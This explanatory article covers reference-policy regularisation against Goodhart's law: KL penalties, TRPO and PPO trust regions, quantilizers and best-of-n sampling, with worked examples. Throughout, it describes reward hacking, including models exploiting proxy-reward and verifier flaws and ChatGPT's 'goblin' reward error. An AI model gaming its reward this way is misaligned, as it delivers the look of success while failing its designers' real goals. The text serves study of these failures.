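# Staying close to a reference policy as a defence against Goodhart's law, and where it fails

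## Proxy rewards, reference policies and the common idea

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in a 1975 article on monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. The usual short wording comes from *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 paper on audit in British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

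The law matters in machine learning because a reinforcement learning system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards whatever earned more of it. Designers can rarely write down a reward that captures everything they want, so they use a score that tracks it roughly. A system strongly optimised for that score tends to find the places where the score is wrong. A common defence is to keep the system's behaviour close to behaviour that people already know to be acceptable. This defence has several forms, which limit different quantities and guard against different errors.

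### True reward, proxy reward and reward error

A British government target once required hospitals to see emergency patients within four hours, and the published results looked good. ISRF's *Target Culture and How To Defeat It*, an essay from a social-research foundation, recounts Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood's finding that hospitals drafted in extra emergency staff and cancelled scheduled operations elsewhere while officials were measuring performance. Managers also kept patients in ambulance queues until they were sure of seeing them within four hours of admission, and some put trolleys in hallways and relabelled them as beds.

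The true reward, V, is what the designers of a system want. Here it is prompt and decent care, which nobody measured directly. The proxy reward, U, is the score that stands in for it, in this case how well a hospital did against the four-hour limit. The reward error, X, is the difference between the two, so U = V + X. A hospital that held patients in ambulances raised X and either left V unchanged or lowered it.

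Milder cases also occur in language models. In April 2026 OpenAI explained why ChatGPT had started mentioning goblins. The company had used a separate reward to train a "nerdy" personality that users could choose. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026), OpenAI's audit compared replies to the same problem and found that this reward scored those containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of datasets. The nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, and the habit then spread to parts of the model where the reward had never applied. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem* (2026) quotes the company: "We unknowingly gave particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures." The true reward here was for a playful, curious style, so the extra reward for mentioning creatures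 was reward error.

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) restate the law as a prediction that true reward should rise at first, peak and then fall as optimisation of the proxy reward increases. They generated small simulated decision problems, drew a true and a proxy reward for each, and increased the optimisation pressure step by step. True reward fell from its peak in 19.3% of the experiments. This suggests that the fall is common but not inevitable, though the percentage depends on how they drew the rewards and is not an estimate for real systems.

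### Policies and the reference policy

A policy assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt, the action is the reply, and the model is the policy. Designers keep the optimised policy, π, close to a reference policy, π0, which some papers call the base policy.

The choice of reference is often natural. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of replies from a starting model. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict which reply they prefer, and its score becomes the proxy reward. Training adjusts the starting model to raise that score. The starting model usually serves as π0, so training stays close to the same model whose replies were used to train the reward model.

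### Measuring closeness

The defence depends on what "close" means. The simplest measure is the probability ratio, which is an action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. Suppose a model gives either an ordinary reply or a harmful one. The reference policy gives the harmful reply 1% of the time, and the new policy gives it 10% of the time. The probability ratio is then 10 for the harmful reply and 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91, for the ordinary one.

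The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, condenses all the ratios into one number. It is the average, under the new policy, of the logarithm of the probability ratio:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(a) × ln( π(a) / π0(a) )

The sum runs over all actions a. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. For the two policies above,

KL(π‖π0) = 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.99) + 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.01) = −0.086 + 0.230 = 0.144 nats.

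The order of the two policies matters. Swapping them means averaging under the reference policy instead:

KL(π0‖π) = 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.90) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.10) = 0.094 − 0.023 = 0.071 nats.

The second figure is about half the first, and in extreme cases the gap is infinite. If a new policy never gives the harmful reply, KL(π‖π0) is ln(1/0.99), about 0.01 nats, but KL(π0‖π) is infinite because the reference policy sometimes gives that reply. RLHF uses KL(π‖π0). A policy can therefore stop taking some of the reference policy's actions while the divergence stays finite, but under any finite limit it cannot start taking an action to which the reference policy gives zero probability.

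In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) measure how far a policy that acts over many steps diverges from the reference policy. They compute the divergence between the two policies' action probabilities in each situation the new policy reaches, then average over those situations.

A small KL divergence does not imply small probability ratios. If a new policy raises an action's probability from one in a million under the reference policy to one in a thousand, and shrinks everything else in proportion, the ratio for that action is 1,000. The KL divergence is still only about 0.006 nats, because the logarithm of 1,000 is about 6.9 and the new policy rarely takes the action. Whether this is harmless depends on how much proxy reward one rare action can earn. It is not harmless when reward error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more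 slowly than any exponential. Other measures respond differently to the same change, including the chi-squared divergence (the variance of the probability ratio under the reference policy) and distances between occupancy measures, which record how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there.

### The argument for staying close

Spelled out, the reasoning behind the defence has three premises and a conclusion:

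1. The proxy reward is accurate on the behaviour that the reference policy commonly produces.
2. The reference policy rarely does great harm.
3. A policy close to the reference policy inherits both properties.
4. So limited optimisation of the proxy reward gains true reward at bounded risk.

Later sections test each premise. None of them is obviously true, and they can fail separately.

The case for premise 1 starts with how people choose proxies. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that a designer pictures some typical range of behaviour and picks a score that works there. For example, in a traffic simulator where a few autonomous cars share the road with human drivers, average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes, because faster traffic means shorter commutes when people drive as they usually do. They therefore define a proxy reward as a score that correlates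 positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits.

The definition does not restrict how proxy and true reward relate away from the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues found that the correlation held under the reference policy but broke down when they optimised the proxy reward without restraint, both in RLHF and in simulations of traffic, a pandemic and blood-glucose control. True reward fell below the reference policy's level. Premise 1 is therefore a local claim, which is why the argument needs premise 3. A positive correlation is also much weaker than accuracy, so a proxy can satisfy the definition and still be wrong about a large minority of actions.

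Instead of keeping the policy close to a reference, designers can keep the proxy reward accurate by updating it during training with fresh data from the current policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) describes this option and notes that it can be costly.

Premise 2 is that the reference policy does little harm on average. This is separate from the proxy reward's accuracy, since the proxy could be accurate on everything the reference policy does while that policy does dreadful things. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the premise with a large heap of apples, one of them rotten. An apple picked at random is very likely safe, even if nobody has inspected it, whereas picking as hard as possible by a flawed criterion might turn up only bad ones. *quantilal control for finite mdps*,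 a post on the AI Alignment Forum, makes the premise exact by assuming that each action has an unknown cost and that the average cost under the reference policy stays below a fixed bound. This requires very little knowledge, since nobody has to say which actions are costly. It does require a trustworthy reference policy, and *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where such a distribution would come from.

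For premise 3 there is a theorem to lean on. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study training in which an automated check, such as a set of software tests, accepts or rejects each reply. They call a reply a hack if the check accepts it although it is wrong. If the KL divergence from the reference policy is K, then a standard result known as Pinsker's inequality gives

| hack rate under π − hack rate under π0 | ≤ √(K/2)

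The same inequality applies to any other fixed set of replies, including the harmful reply in the example above. There K was 0.144 nats, so the bound allows the rate of harm to rise by up to 27 percentage points, whereas the actual rise was 9 points. At K = 2 nats the right-hand side reaches 1 and the bound no longer rules anything out. The bound therefore supports the inheritance described in premise 3, but only loosely, and the support weakens as the policy moves away from the reference.

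Moya and colleagues note that the inequality guarantees a low hack rate only if K is small and the reference policy's hack rate is also low, so premise 3 cannot replace premise 2. They also note that it limits the size of the change but not its direction, because KL divergence depends only on the two policies, not on which accepted replies are correct. At the same divergence of 0.1 nats, a policy can produce fewer hacks than the reference policy or more.

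In the conclusion, the bounded risk follows from premises 2 and 3, but the gain in true reward depends on premise 1, because only the proxy reward gives the optimisation a direction. A policy that follows a misleading score while staying close to its reference will still get worse, though slowly.

Ackermann and colleagues observe that penalising KL divergence from the reference policy also slows training and limits how much a policy can learn. They note that some recent teams have dropped the penalty where a fixed rule supplies the reward, as in mathematics problems with a known answer. They think dropping it still risks reward hacking, the exploitation of flaws in the proxy reward, when the score comes from a reward model or from another language model acting as judge.

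### Four methods side by side

Four kinds of method apply the idea. Trust regions limit how far a policy may move in a single training update. Quantilizers, the work of MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor (*New paper*, 2015), pick at random from the best-scoring fraction q of the reference policy's actions. KL penalties subtract from the proxy reward a multiple of the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy. Early stopping ends optimisation before the proxy reward reaches its maximum.

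| Method | Reference policy | Distance limited | Error guarded against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust regions | Moving: the policy that collected the latest data | KL divergence or probability ratio, at each update | Unreliable estimates of how much better one action is than another |
| Quantilizers | Fixed | Largest probability ratio, at most 1/q | Hidden costs whose average under the reference policy is low |
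| KL penalties | Usually fixed; some training runs reset it | KL divergence from the reference policy | Reward error on replies unlike those behind the reward model |
| Early stopping | Fixed: the policy at the start of training | None directly; the amount of optimisation | Reward error that outweighs the gains beyond some point |

Trust regions and KL penalties can use the same formula for different purposes. Kwa and colleagues explain that a trust region limits distance from the policy that collected the data, which keeps the estimates of each action's advantage reliable enough for the next update to help. In RLHF those estimates are already accurate but the reward function is wrong, so the KL penalty has to limit the damage from reward error.

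## Trust regions: limiting each update

A trust region keeps each update close to the policy that collected the latest data, because the system's estimates of which actions did better than average apply to that policy. The updated policy then collects fresh data, and the next update starts from that policy.

### Why the estimates hold only nearby

The advantage A(s, a) measures how much better action a is than the old policy's average in state s. It is the total reward from taking a once and then following the old policy, minus the total reward from following the old policy throughout. A reward t steps ahead has weight γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. Policy-gradient methods change the policy in the direction that most increases the average advantage.

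Suppose a simulated walking robot learns that leaning forward has a positive advantage. This estimate comes from postures the old policy reaches, and it measures the effect of leaning once and then returning to the old gait. A new policy that leans at every step soon reaches postures that rarely appear in the data, and the robot may fall over.

An exact formula links the two policies. Let J be a policy's expected total reward and d(s) the discounted number of visits it makes to state s. Then

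J(π_new) = J(π_old) + Σ_s d_new(s) Σ_a π_new(a|s) A_old(s, a)

Nobody knows d_new before running the new policy, so the methods use d_old instead, which gives the surrogate objective L(π_new). *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) notes that L and J have the same value and the same slope at the old policy. A small enough step that raises L therefore also raises J, but this does not establish how small the step must be. The paper's proof shows that L correctly accounts for the first time in a run that the new policy chooses differently from the old one, and goes wrong only from the second time onwards. If the policies disagree with probability α at each step, the error is therefore of order α².

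### From conservative policy iteration to TRPO

The idea of limiting the step for this reason goes back to Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. They were worried about greedy methods, which switch outright to the actions with the highest estimated value. If those estimates are wrong by up to some amount, the policy's performance can fall by 2γ/(1−γ) times that amount, which is 198 times at γ = 0.99. Their alternative, conservative policy iteration, mixes a little of the greedy policy π′ into the old one:

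π_new = (1 − α) π_old + α π′

They proved that a small enough α guarantees an improvement whenever π′ has a positive average advantage over the states that the old policy visits, but the safe α can be tiny. If that average advantage is a tenth of the maximum reward, in their normalised units, and γ = 0.99, their formula gives α = 0.00025, so the new policy follows π′ about once in 4,000 choices.

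Mixtures are awkward to use with neural networks, so Schulman and colleagues extended the result to any pair of policies. They replaced α with a distance between the policies and obtained the lower bound behind trust region policy optimization (TRPO):

J(π_new) ≥ L(π_new) − C × max_s KL(π_old‖π_new), where C = 4γM/(1−γ)²

M is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state. When π_new = π_old, the divergence is zero and the two sides are equal, so an update that maximises the right-hand side never lowers J.

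The guarantee is very cautious. With M = 1 and γ = 0.99, C is 39,600, so a divergence of 0.01 nats subtracts 396 from the bound. The surrogate can gain at most 100 in that setting, because the discounted visits sum to 1/(1−γ) = 100 and no advantage exceeds 1. The bound then permits only far smaller steps. TRPO in practice drops the penalty and solves a constrained problem instead:

maximise L(π_new) subject to average_s KL(π_old‖π_new) ≤ δ

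Schulman and colleagues used δ = 0.01 in all their experiments. Unlike the theory, the practical version averages the divergence over states instead of taking the maximum. It also estimates advantages from samples, while the proof assumes exact ones. The proof therefore covers the error from reusing the old policy's states, but not sampling noise.

The approximations did little visible harm. TRPO learned swimming, hopping and walking gaits in simulation, whereas a related method with a fixed penalty coefficient failed to make the hopper and walker move forward. The maximum-divergence version was practical only on a simple pole-balancing task, where it learned somewhat more slowly than TRPO. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later proved that the average-divergence constraint limits how much performance an update can lose in the worst case, which is weaker than a guarantee of improvement.

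TRPO's KL divergence is an average over the old policy's actions. This is the opposite direction from the KL divergence in RLHF, which averages over the outputs of the policy being trained. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds in either direction, since Pinsker's inequality applies to both. The two divergences are usually close for steps as small as TRPO's.

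### PPO's clipped probability ratio

TRPO is relatively complicated to implement. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced its constraint with a change to the objective. Their method, PPO, computes the probability ratio r = π_new(a|s)/π_old(a|s) for each action in the data and averages this term:

min( r × A, clip(r, 1−ε, 1+ε) × A )

The clip function returns r unchanged if r is between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and otherwise returns the nearer endpoint. The usual ε is 0.2, so the interval runs from 0.8 to 1.2.

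In this example, the old policy gave an action a probability of 0.10. The table shows that action's term in the objective for several new probabilities, first with an advantage of +2 and then with −2.

| New probability | Ratio r | Term if A = +2 | Term if A = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −1.6 |
| 0.08 | 0.8 | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| 0.10 | 1.0 | 2.0 | −2.0 |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 2.4 | −2.4 |
| 0.15 | 1.5 | 2.4 | −3.0 |

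With A = +2, the term rises as the action becomes more probable, up to 2.4 at a probability of 0.12. Beyond that point r × A continues to 3.0, but the clipped value stays at 2.4, so the minimum of the two is also 2.4. Because the term is flat there, it provides no gradient for raising the probability further. With A = −2, the term is flat below a probability of 0.08, so lowering the probability past that point doesn't increase it.

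The minimum matters when an update has moved an action's probability the wrong way. If a good action's probability has fallen to 0.05, the clipped value would be 1.6 and have no slope. The minimum selects the unclipped value of 1.0, whose slope pushes the probability back up. *KLip-PPO* (2026) therefore describes the minimum as a one-sided trust region.

PPO makes several passes over one batch of data with this objective. It then treats the updated policy as the old policy, collects another batch and starts again with every ratio at 1. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, and the best KL-penalised version averaged 0.74. The version with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39, which was negative because training went very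 badly on one task.

### How far clipping limits one update

If every ratio stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, the KL divergence of the new policy from the old one could not exceed about 0.02 nats. PPO does not enforce that range. A flat term in the objective removes the incentive to go further, but it does not pull the policy back. One large step can move a ratio from 1.1 to 1.5, and updates for other actions can move it too, because all actions share the same network parameters.

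Recent work agrees that clipping is not a strict limit. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) credits Wang and colleagues with showing in 2020 that clipping fails to bound the KL divergence. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that PPO cannot keep the probability ratio inside the clipping interval. *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) measured the divergence on four simulated control tasks. TRPO stayed at its limit of 0.01 nats, while PPO's divergence built up past 0.04 nats in most of the tasks over ten passes through each batch.

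Language models add a difficulty because they choose from a very large number of tokens (words or pieces of words), and PPO checks the ratio only for the token produced. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this a noisy, single-sample estimate of the real divergence. For example, raising a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.003 gives a ratio of 3, far outside the clipping interval, but moves only 0.2% of the total probability. Lowering a token's probability from 0.90 to 0.72 gives a ratio of 0.8, which the clip allows, but moves 18%. The paper proposes limiting an estimate of the divergence instead of the ratio.

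Under suitable conditions, each update does stay small. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Path Not Taken* that clipping, even without a KL term, keeps the divergence of a single update on the order of ε² if the steps are small. Much of the limit comes from that condition. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) observes that with a small enough learning rate, the ratios stay near 1 and the clip never takes effect, so the learning rate limits the step instead. Implementations also often stop an update once the divergence measured on a small batch passes a threshold, according to *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026).

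Clipping is thus a useful but imperfect limit on a single update. *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) argues that the clipped objective does not define a formal trust region, but still has theoretical guarantees of improvement under a broader framework called mirror learning.

### Correct reward, moving reference

All these guarantees concern improvement in J, the expected total reward the system receives. If designers supply a proxy reward U, J is the expected total proxy reward. TRPO's bound guards against misjudging how much U a new policy will earn, but not against errors in U itself. An accurate estimate can give a large positive advantage to an action that exploits those errors, and a trust region still lets the policy adopt that action gradually.

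The trust region also does not limit how far the policy eventually moves, because its reference policy changes with every update. For example, if a policy's action is a single number drawn from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1, the KL divergence between two such policies is half the squared distance between their means. A step of 0.01 nats therefore moves the mean by √0.02, or about 0.141. If the proxy reward keeps rising in one direction, every update moves the mean the same way. After 1,000 updates, the mean has moved about 141.4, and the divergence from the starting policy is 141.4²/2 ≈ 10,000 nats.

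After 1,000 equal steps of 0.01 nats in the same direction, the KL divergence from the starting policy is 10,000 nats, not the 10 nats found by adding up the steps. Distances between the means add, but the divergence grows with the square of the distance, so n steps give n² times the divergence of one step. At the fifteenth update the divergence passes 2 nats, beyond which Pinsker's inequality no longer limits the total variation distance between the policies. If each step went left or right at random, the expected divergence after 1,000 updates would be only 10 nats. A persistent reward error is dangerous because it pushes the steps in the same direction.

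Small updates can also add up to a large change when the probability ratio is clipped. Suppose a policy chooses between two replies, one of them harmful. The reference policy gives the harmful reply 1% of the time, but a faulty reward model prefers it. If each update multiplies that reply's probability by 1.2, the largest increase that clipping rewards, the policy gives it 55% of the time after 22 updates. The KL divergence of each update is at most 0.02 nats, and every ratio stays between 0.8 and 1.2, but the final policy is about 1.9 nats from the reference.

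Drift can stay limited even with a moving reference if the steps shrink fast enough. In *Coupling-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Co-Evolving Graph Games*, Kim, Lan and Montreuil (2026) penalise divergence from the previous policy with a coefficient that grows as the 3/2 power of the update number. They prove that the sum of the step-to-step divergences then stays below a fixed ceiling, however long training runs. In the Gaussian example, with a first step of 0.01 nats, their schedule would keep the policy within about 0.07 nats of its starting point forever. However, the shrinking steps slow learning almost to a halt.

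They prove that PPO's clipped update has no such ceiling on iterations where the clip does not bind. In their simulations of infrastructure planning, the summed divergence levelled off under their own method but kept rising, by widely varying amounts, under PPO. The setting is specialised, and the theorem applies to an idealised form of their update rather than the one they ran. Their findings are consistent with Zhu and colleagues' result, which limits a single step but not the total.

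### Two references in RLHF

RLHF with PPO has to deal with both stale estimates and a faulty reward, so it compares the model in training with two other policies. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning in Vision*, a survey, keep them apart in the notation: π_old produced the current batch of replies, while a frozen reference, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning, plays the role of π0. The training reward for each token is

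reward model's score − β × ln( π(token) / π0(token) )

The system estimates advantages from this reduced reward and uses them in PPO's objective, where the clipped ratio is π/π_old. Suppose the frozen model gives a token a probability of 0.10, last iteration's policy gives it 0.30 and the current policy gives it 0.33. The clipped ratio measures only the change since the last iteration, so it is 1.1, well inside the interval. The ratio to the frozen model measures the whole change since training began. It is 3.3, and with β = 0.1 the formula deducts about 0.12 from the reward.

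The terminology tends to blur the difference. Bista (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, calls the KL penalty the trust region of RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) more carefully distinguishes the policy that sampled the replies, which lags behind the current one, from the frozen model used in the KL term.

A KL penalty can also limit each update, as a trust region does, if its reference is a recent policy. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) describes experiments that trained models from scratch, with no earlier model to stay close to, and penalised divergence from the policy that had just generated the data. On tasks that gave a reward only at the end, errors rose during training without that penalty. Some training runs reset the reference periodically, so it is neither fixed throughout training nor always the latest policy.

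Other methods drop the frozen model. Zhu and colleagues give the example of DAPO, an algorithm for training language models on automatically checkable tasks. It keeps the clip but sets β to zero, so its objective doesn't refer to the starting model. Total drift then depends on the number and size of the updates and how consistently they point in the same direction.

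## Quantilizers and best-of-n sampling: capping how much any action's probability can grow

A quantilizer caps the ratio of each action's probability to its probability under a fixed reference policy. The cap applies to the final policy, so many small updates cannot add up to a larger change than the cap allows. Quantilizers are attractive mainly because they limit the damage from a faulty proxy reward even when nobody knows which actions the proxy scores wrongly.

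### Sampling from the top fraction

To build a q-quantilizer, rank the reference policy's actions by proxy reward and keep the best-scoring ones until their reference probabilities add up to q. Then sample from the kept actions in proportion to those probabilities. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, writes the resulting policy as follows:

- π_q(a) = π0(a)/q for actions above the cutoff
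- π_q(a) = whatever probability remains, for the action at the cutoff
- π_q(a) = 0 for actions below it

Suppose the reference policy chooses among four actions with probabilities 0.05, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.50, listed from the highest proxy reward to the lowest. A 0.1-quantilizer gives the first action a probability of 0.05/0.1 = 0.5. The second action gets the remaining 0.5, and the others get nothing. At q = 1 the quantilizer is the reference policy. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser that chooses only among actions the reference policy sometimes takes.

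A system can quantilize without listing every action. It first draws many replies from the reference policy to estimate the score that only a fraction q of them reach, then keeps drawing until a reply reaches that score. The second step takes 1/q draws on average. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) analyse this procedure under the name rewind-and-repeat in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*.

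### Why the expected cost grows by at most 1/q

Taylor's motivating case, in MIRI's summary, is an agent that has to win money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. Let C(a) be the hidden cost of an action, such as its contribution to a crash, and assume that it is never negative. By construction, π_q(a) ≤ π0(a)/q for every action. Multiplying both sides by C(a) and summing over actions gives

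Σ π_q(a) C(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ π0(a) C(a)

The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times the reference policy's. The proof needs non-negative costs, because multiplying by a negative number would reverse the inequality.

If human traders cause $10 of unnoticed damage per decision on average, a 0.01-quantilizer that uses them as its reference causes at most $1,000 of such damage per decision on average.

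When the proxy reward never underrates an action, the reward error X can play the part of the cost. Since V = U − X, the bound becomes a guarantee about true reward:

E_q[V] ≥ E_q[U] − (1/q) E_0[X]

E_q is the average under the quantilizer and E_0 the average under the reference policy.

### What makes the quantilizer optimal

Suppose the designer knows only that the average cost under the reference policy is at most k, and an adversary chooses the costs after seeing the designer's policy π. The adversary does best by putting all the cost on the action a with the largest probability ratio, t = π(a)/π0(a), and setting that cost to k/π0(a). The average cost is then exactly k under the reference policy and tk under π. The proof above, with t in place of 1/q, shows that no choice of costs can make the average under π higher.

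The worst-case harm from any policy thus depends only on its largest probability ratio relative to the reference policy. If the policy ever takes an action that the reference policy never takes, the worst-case harm has no limit.

Keeping every ratio at or below 1/q limits each action's probability to π0(a)/q. The quantilizer maximizes proxy reward within this limit by giving the top-scoring action its full π0(a)/q, then the next, until the probabilities sum to 1. No other policy with the same worst-case cost earns more proxy reward.

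The result is optimal for a designer who knows almost nothing about the costs, but a designer who knows that they come mostly from one recognisable kind of action can do better by avoiding it.

Other ways of mixing imitation with optimisation can lack such a guarantee. *When to use quantilization*, a post on the same theory, gives the example of an agent that picks the single action with the highest sum of proxy reward and a bonus for being likely under the reference policy. If actions form a continuum, each one has probability zero under the reference policy, so the ratio of the chosen action's new probability to its reference probability is infinite. The KL penalty in RLHF is different, because its optimal policy spreads probability over many replies.

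### A worked example with 1,000 replies

Suppose a reference policy gives each of 1,000 possible replies the same probability. For 999 of them, the proxy reward equals the true reward, and the values are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The last reply exploits a flaw in the proxy, so its proxy reward is 10 but its true reward is −100.

| Policy | Chance of the bad reply | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
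|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy (q = 1) | 0.1% | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | 0.2% | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1% | 1.04 | −0.06 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 10% | 1.90 | −9.1 |
| Maximiser | 100% | 10 | −100 |

At q = 0.5 the quantilizer keeps 500 replies: the bad one and 499 good ones whose true reward averages about 0.75. The average true reward over all 500 is (499 × 0.75 − 100)/500, or about 0.55. Discarding the worse half of the good replies raises the average by more than doubling the chance of the bad reply lowers it. At q = 0.01 only nine good replies remain to offset the bad one.

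True reward peaks near q = 0.45 and falls below the reference policy's level once q drops under about 0.2. Proxy reward rises all the way down the table, so a designer who watches only that column won't see true reward fall.

In this example, the quantilizer earns exactly the guaranteed minimum. The bad reply's reward error is 110, which averages 0.11 under the reference policy, so at q = 0.01 the guarantee is 1.90 − 0.11/0.01 = −9.1. The example is the worst case an adversary could construct, with all the error on one action inside the top fraction.

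### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling draws n replies from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. Language-model developers use it widely because it needs no further training. It also caps the probability ratio at n, because a reply can be returned only if it appears among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n × π0(a). By the same proof as before, the expected hidden cost is at most n times the reference policy's.

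A quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same cap but treats the kept actions differently. It raises nearly all of them by the full factor, whereas best-of-n favours them gradually. Let u be the share of reference draws that score below a given reply. If no two draws ever tie, best-of-n multiplies that reply's probability by n × u^(n−1), which is close to n for the very best replies and small for mediocre ones. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio under the new policy gives the KL divergence:

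KL = ∫₀¹ n u^(n−1) × ln( n u^(n−1) ) du = ln n − (n−1)/n

The quantilizer's ratio is 1/q for every action it keeps, except for any action it keeps only in part at the cutoff, so its divergence is ln(1/q). The table compares the two methods under the same cap. The win rate is how often a reply scores higher on the proxy than a fresh draw from the reference policy.

| Cap on the ratio | KL, best-of-n | KL, quantilizer | Win rate, best-of-n | Win rate, quantilizer |
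|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 nats | 0.69 nats | 67% | 75% |
| 10 | 1.40 nats | 2.30 nats | 91% | 95% |
| 100 | 3.62 nats | 4.61 nats | 99.0% | 99.5% |

The quantilizer wins more often than best-of-n at every cap, as the optimality result implies. In the 1,000-reply example, best-of-2 has an average true reward of about 0.47, against 0.55 for the quantilizer with q = 0.5. The order reverses if the designer limits KL divergence instead. At 1.40 nats, a quantilizer has q = 0.25 and wins 88% of the time, less often than best-of-10. Beirami and colleagues likewise found that best-of-n raised reward more for a given divergence, while rewind-and-repeat raised it more for a given amount of computation.

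They also showed that the KL formula, ln n − (n−1)/n, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound when the same reply can come up twice. With two equally likely replies, the true divergence cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when every reply is so improbable that repeats are rare. For Google's Gemma 9B model and the prompt "What is the capital of France?", it overstated the divergence even at n of about 20. The cap on the probability ratio holds whether or not replies repeat.

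### When the proxy also underrates actions

The cost bound assumes that hidden effects are never good. Real actions can have unseen benefits, and a quantilizer may stop taking the beneficial ones. Suppose a reference policy takes actions A and B half the time each. B scores higher on the proxy but does 1,000 units of hidden harm, while A does 1,000 units of hidden good. The hidden effects average zero under the reference policy, so that policy looks safe. A 0.5-quantilizer always takes B and does 1,000 units of harm. Scaling up both effects equally can make this harm arbitrarily large while the average under the reference policy stays at zero.

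Carey worked out which policy has the best guarantee under different assumptions about the reward error. In each case, the designer knows that the error averages at most k under the reference policy.

| What else the designer knows | Policy with the best guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|
| The proxy underrates no action by more than c | A quantilizer |
| The proxy overrates no action by more than c | The maximiser or the reference policy |
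| Nothing | The reference policy |

In the first case, the guarantee is weaker than Taylor's original by c(1−q)/q, which is 9 units of true reward when q = 0.1 and c = 1. When the proxy can overrate an action only slightly, the maximiser can lose at most c, so caution can prevent only a small loss.

If the adversary can assign unlimited harm or benefit to any action, only exact imitation of the reference policy is safe. Any other policy makes some action more likely and another less likely, so the adversary can make the first very harmful and the second very beneficial.

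The guarantee holds again under a stronger premise, in which the designer bounds the average overestimate rather than the average error, counting the error as zero wherever the proxy is too low. The original proof then applies, because true reward is never less than proxy reward minus the overestimate, and the overestimate is never negative. In the example with A and B, the average overestimate under the reference policy is 500. Dividing by q = 0.5 gives an upper bound of 1,000 on the loss, which equals the actual loss. This premise is harder to satisfy because large hidden benefits in the reference policy no longer offset large hidden harms.

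Which premise is realistic depends on the task. *When to use quantilization* argues for modelling errors as unlimited in both directions for a fully general autonomous agent, because its actions could have far-reaching effects of either kind. A quantilizer suits a narrower task in which modest improvement on human performance is enough, people have expressed everything important in either the reward or their demonstrations, and the system won't displace rare actions with huge unseen benefits. If the proxy varies little across the reference policy's actions, a quantilizer gains little over imitation.

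A discussion under the post raises another problem with the example of hiring teachers by their pupils' test scores. Picking at random from teachers above some score works if only a fixed amount of performance in the population is counterfeit. But if every teacher responds by teaching to the test as hard as possible, counterfeit performance may have no limit. The theorem assumes that the reference policy stays fixed, which may not be true when people know about the selection rule.

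### Repeated decisions

The factor 1/q applies to a single choice. If a system quantilizes separately at each of T steps, the probability ratio for a whole sequence of actions is the product of the ratios at each step, so it can reach (1/q)^T.

If a disaster requires ten unusual actions in a row, and the reference policy takes each with probability 0.1, the whole sequence occurs once in 10 billion runs. But if each action makes up the top 10% by proxy reward at its step, a 0.1-quantilizer that chooses one action at a time takes all ten, and the disaster is certain. MIRI's summary also lists repeated games among the cases where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

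The factor doesn't compound if the decisions are independent and each causes its own harm. If each decision's expected harm is at most ten times what it would be under the reference policy, the total expected harm is also at most ten times as high. The factor can compound only if the harm depends on how the actions combine.

A designer can also quantilize once, over complete plans. No plan's probability can then grow by more than a factor of 1/q, however long the plan is, but each step can improve much less. For example, spreading a total factor of 10 evenly over ten decisions means sampling from the top 79% at each, since 0.79 to the tenth power is about 0.1.

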